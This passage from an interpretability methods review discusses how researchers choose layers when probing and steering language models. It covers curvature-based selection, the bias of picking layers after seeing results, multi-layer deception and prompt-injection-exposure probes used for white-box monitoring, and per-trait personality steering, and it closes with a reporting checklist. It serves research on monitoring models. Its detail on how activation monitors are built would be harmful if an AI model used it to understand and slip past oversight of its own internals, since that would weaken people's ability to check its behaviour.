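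**A fixed relative depth** needs no search and can't inflate the results if the researcher sets it in advance. But the depths in use differ widely. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses 44%, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses 80%. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 95%, because earlier studies had found rich information about meaning in middle to high layers. For detection, the flat curves make most depths from the middle to about 80% reasonable. A depth of 95% is riskier, because the last layer did much worse in Qwen2.5. For steering, the Llama results above are a strong argument against any fixed depth.

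**Curvature.** Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the steering vector. Let L(v) be the loss on a token that signals the desired behaviour when the researcher steers with vector v. The matrix of second derivatives, which they call the steering Hessian, is

H(i, j) = ∂²L / ∂v(i) ∂v(j)

For example, if L = 50 × v(1)² + 0.5 × v(2)², a step of 0.1 from zero raises the loss by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.005 along the second. Azizi and colleagues call the first kind of direction "sharp" and the second "flat". They found that steering only along the sharp part of a difference of means usually favoured the unwanted behaviour, while steering along the flat part was more reliable.

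One way to choose a layer is to calculate the matrix at a few candidate layers, which takes about 40 seconds each on one graphics processor, and test the vector that the curvature gives at each layer. The layer chosen is the one with the lowest "anti-steer" rate on a small validation set, which is the share of prompts on which the steered model ranks the unwanted token above the wanted one.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies by task and model. For refusing harmful requests, it was layer 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. Part of this variation comes from which layers they tested, since they tried only three for each combination of task and model. In Mistral, these were layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal but 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy. The best of the three layers can still work poorly, as in Qwen, where the flat vector for refusal had an anti-steer rate of 71%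 at layer 20.

### Choosing a layer by the result

A stronger bias arises when researchers choose the layer that shows the effect they want to report. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models recover from being steered towards irrelevant concepts. In one case, a model steered towards body positions began to answer a probability question by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question.

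In one steering study, researchers aimed to steer each model at about 60% of its depth. For Gemma-2-27B, sparse autoencoders were available only at layers 10, 22 and 34, so they tested layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where the model recovered from steering more often. For Llama-3.3-70B, the autoencoder came from layer 50 (62.5% depth), but they steered at layer 33 (41.3%) because that layer gave higher-quality results and the recovery was easier to interpret.

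In the main comparison, which was between models, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of responses and the four others in less than 1%. The choice of layer for Gemma tends to narrow this gap, because it gives a smaller model its better layer. The choice for Llama may widen it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance. If so, some of Llama's advantage may come from its earlier layer, because they steered the other models at 48% to 62% of their depth.

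They disclose all this in an appendix and write that the choice "could introduce bias". They also state that they had settled on layer 33 before the main ablation experiments. These details make the paper more trustworthy than if it had given only the final layer numbers, because a reader can see which comparison might be biased and could test it by steering all five models at both depths.

### Probes that read several layers

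Combining layers avoids having to pick one. The simplest method is to train a separate probe at each layer and average their scores. To detect false answers, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) proposes *LayerMix*, which ranks the layers by cross-validation and averages the probes from the best K. The best single layer differed between models and datasets, but the good layers formed a continuous band, so an average over the band should depend less on the choice of any one layer.

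*Telling FIBS* (2026) averages probes for deception and chooses the layers by training loss alone:

score = average of σ(s(l)) over the layers whose training loss is below 0.6

Here s(l) is the raw score of the probe at layer l, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. One version also subtracts the same score for a truthful answer. A probe that always guesses has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the rule removes only layers whose probes have learned almost nothing. In the final probes, the highest loss was 0.51, and all six layers stayed in. The rule has little effect here, but it prevents the researcher from tuning the choice of layers on the test data.

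Another method joins the activations of several layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. The gains have been disappointing:

| Study | Layers joined | Result compared with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | All | About equal for linear probes, worse for small MLP probes |
| *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) | Three neighbours | Mean AUROC falls from .964 to .956, and results vary more |

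A likely reason is that neighbouring layers contain mostly the same information, while each added layer gives the probe more weights. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per layer, a linear probe on all the layers has 131,072 weights, compared with 4,096 for a probe on one layer, so it overfits more easily. The second study also used the same learning rate and number of training rounds for all the probes, which may not have suited the longer vectors.

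*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) shortens the input by first compressing each layer's activation. A small transformer then processes the layers as a sequence and learns which ones to attend to for each response. This could help when a concept becomes readable at different depths in different texts, but it requires training and running a second network, which is harder to interpret than a direction.

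For monitoring, one well-chosen layer is a good default, and averaging a few layers protects against a bad choice with little extra computation. Joining layers makes more sense when the information is spread across them, as in the small model where no single layer contained the full belief state.

### Layers chosen for each trait

Steering methods can also choose different layers for different concepts. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Big Five traits. The method first finds a default layer for each trait by adding a small push at each layer and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change on neutral prompts. For each new prompt, it also finds the layer where steering changes the output scores most. It then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the default and 0.2 on the other.

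On a personality questionnaire, this combination separated high from low settings of a trait more strongly than either layer alone. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap between the two settings was 2.64 points on a five-point scale. But steering towards neuroticism lowered the fluency score from 4.3 to 3.4, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell by up to six percentage points, depending on the trait and direction.

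The selection rule selects the layer where steering changes the output most, even if the change isn't towards the trait. Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that the directions with the largest effects on the output can be the least reliable, so the rule could select a layer where steering only disrupts the output. Steering with a random direction at each layer would provide a baseline, and scoring the output for the trait itself would be even better.

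Bhandari and colleagues also take a weighted average of each trait's directions across all layers and add this vector wherever they steer. Since directions change with depth, the average may fit no layer well. A simple baseline would be to choose a layer for each trait and use that layer's own direction.

### What a claim about a layer should report

Missing details can make a result impossible to assess. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats its results for OLMo-2 as merely descriptive because the code that produced the probes is not in the release, so nobody can check how it selected layers. A paper that names a layer of emergence should state:

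- the exact model, the number of layers, and whether layer 0 is the embedding or the first layer's output
- the token position, or how the researchers averaged over tokens
- what "emerges" means, with the measure, the threshold and when they set it
- the full curve over layers, with the embedding, a word-only classifier and an untrained model for comparison
- how many layers, probes and prompts they tried, and which data they used to choose among them
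- a range of layers from resampling, and whether it holds for texts from another source
- the results of interventions at that layer and at others of similar depth, if the claim is that the model uses the concept
- any choice of layer they made after seeing the results
- the code and the score of every text at every layer
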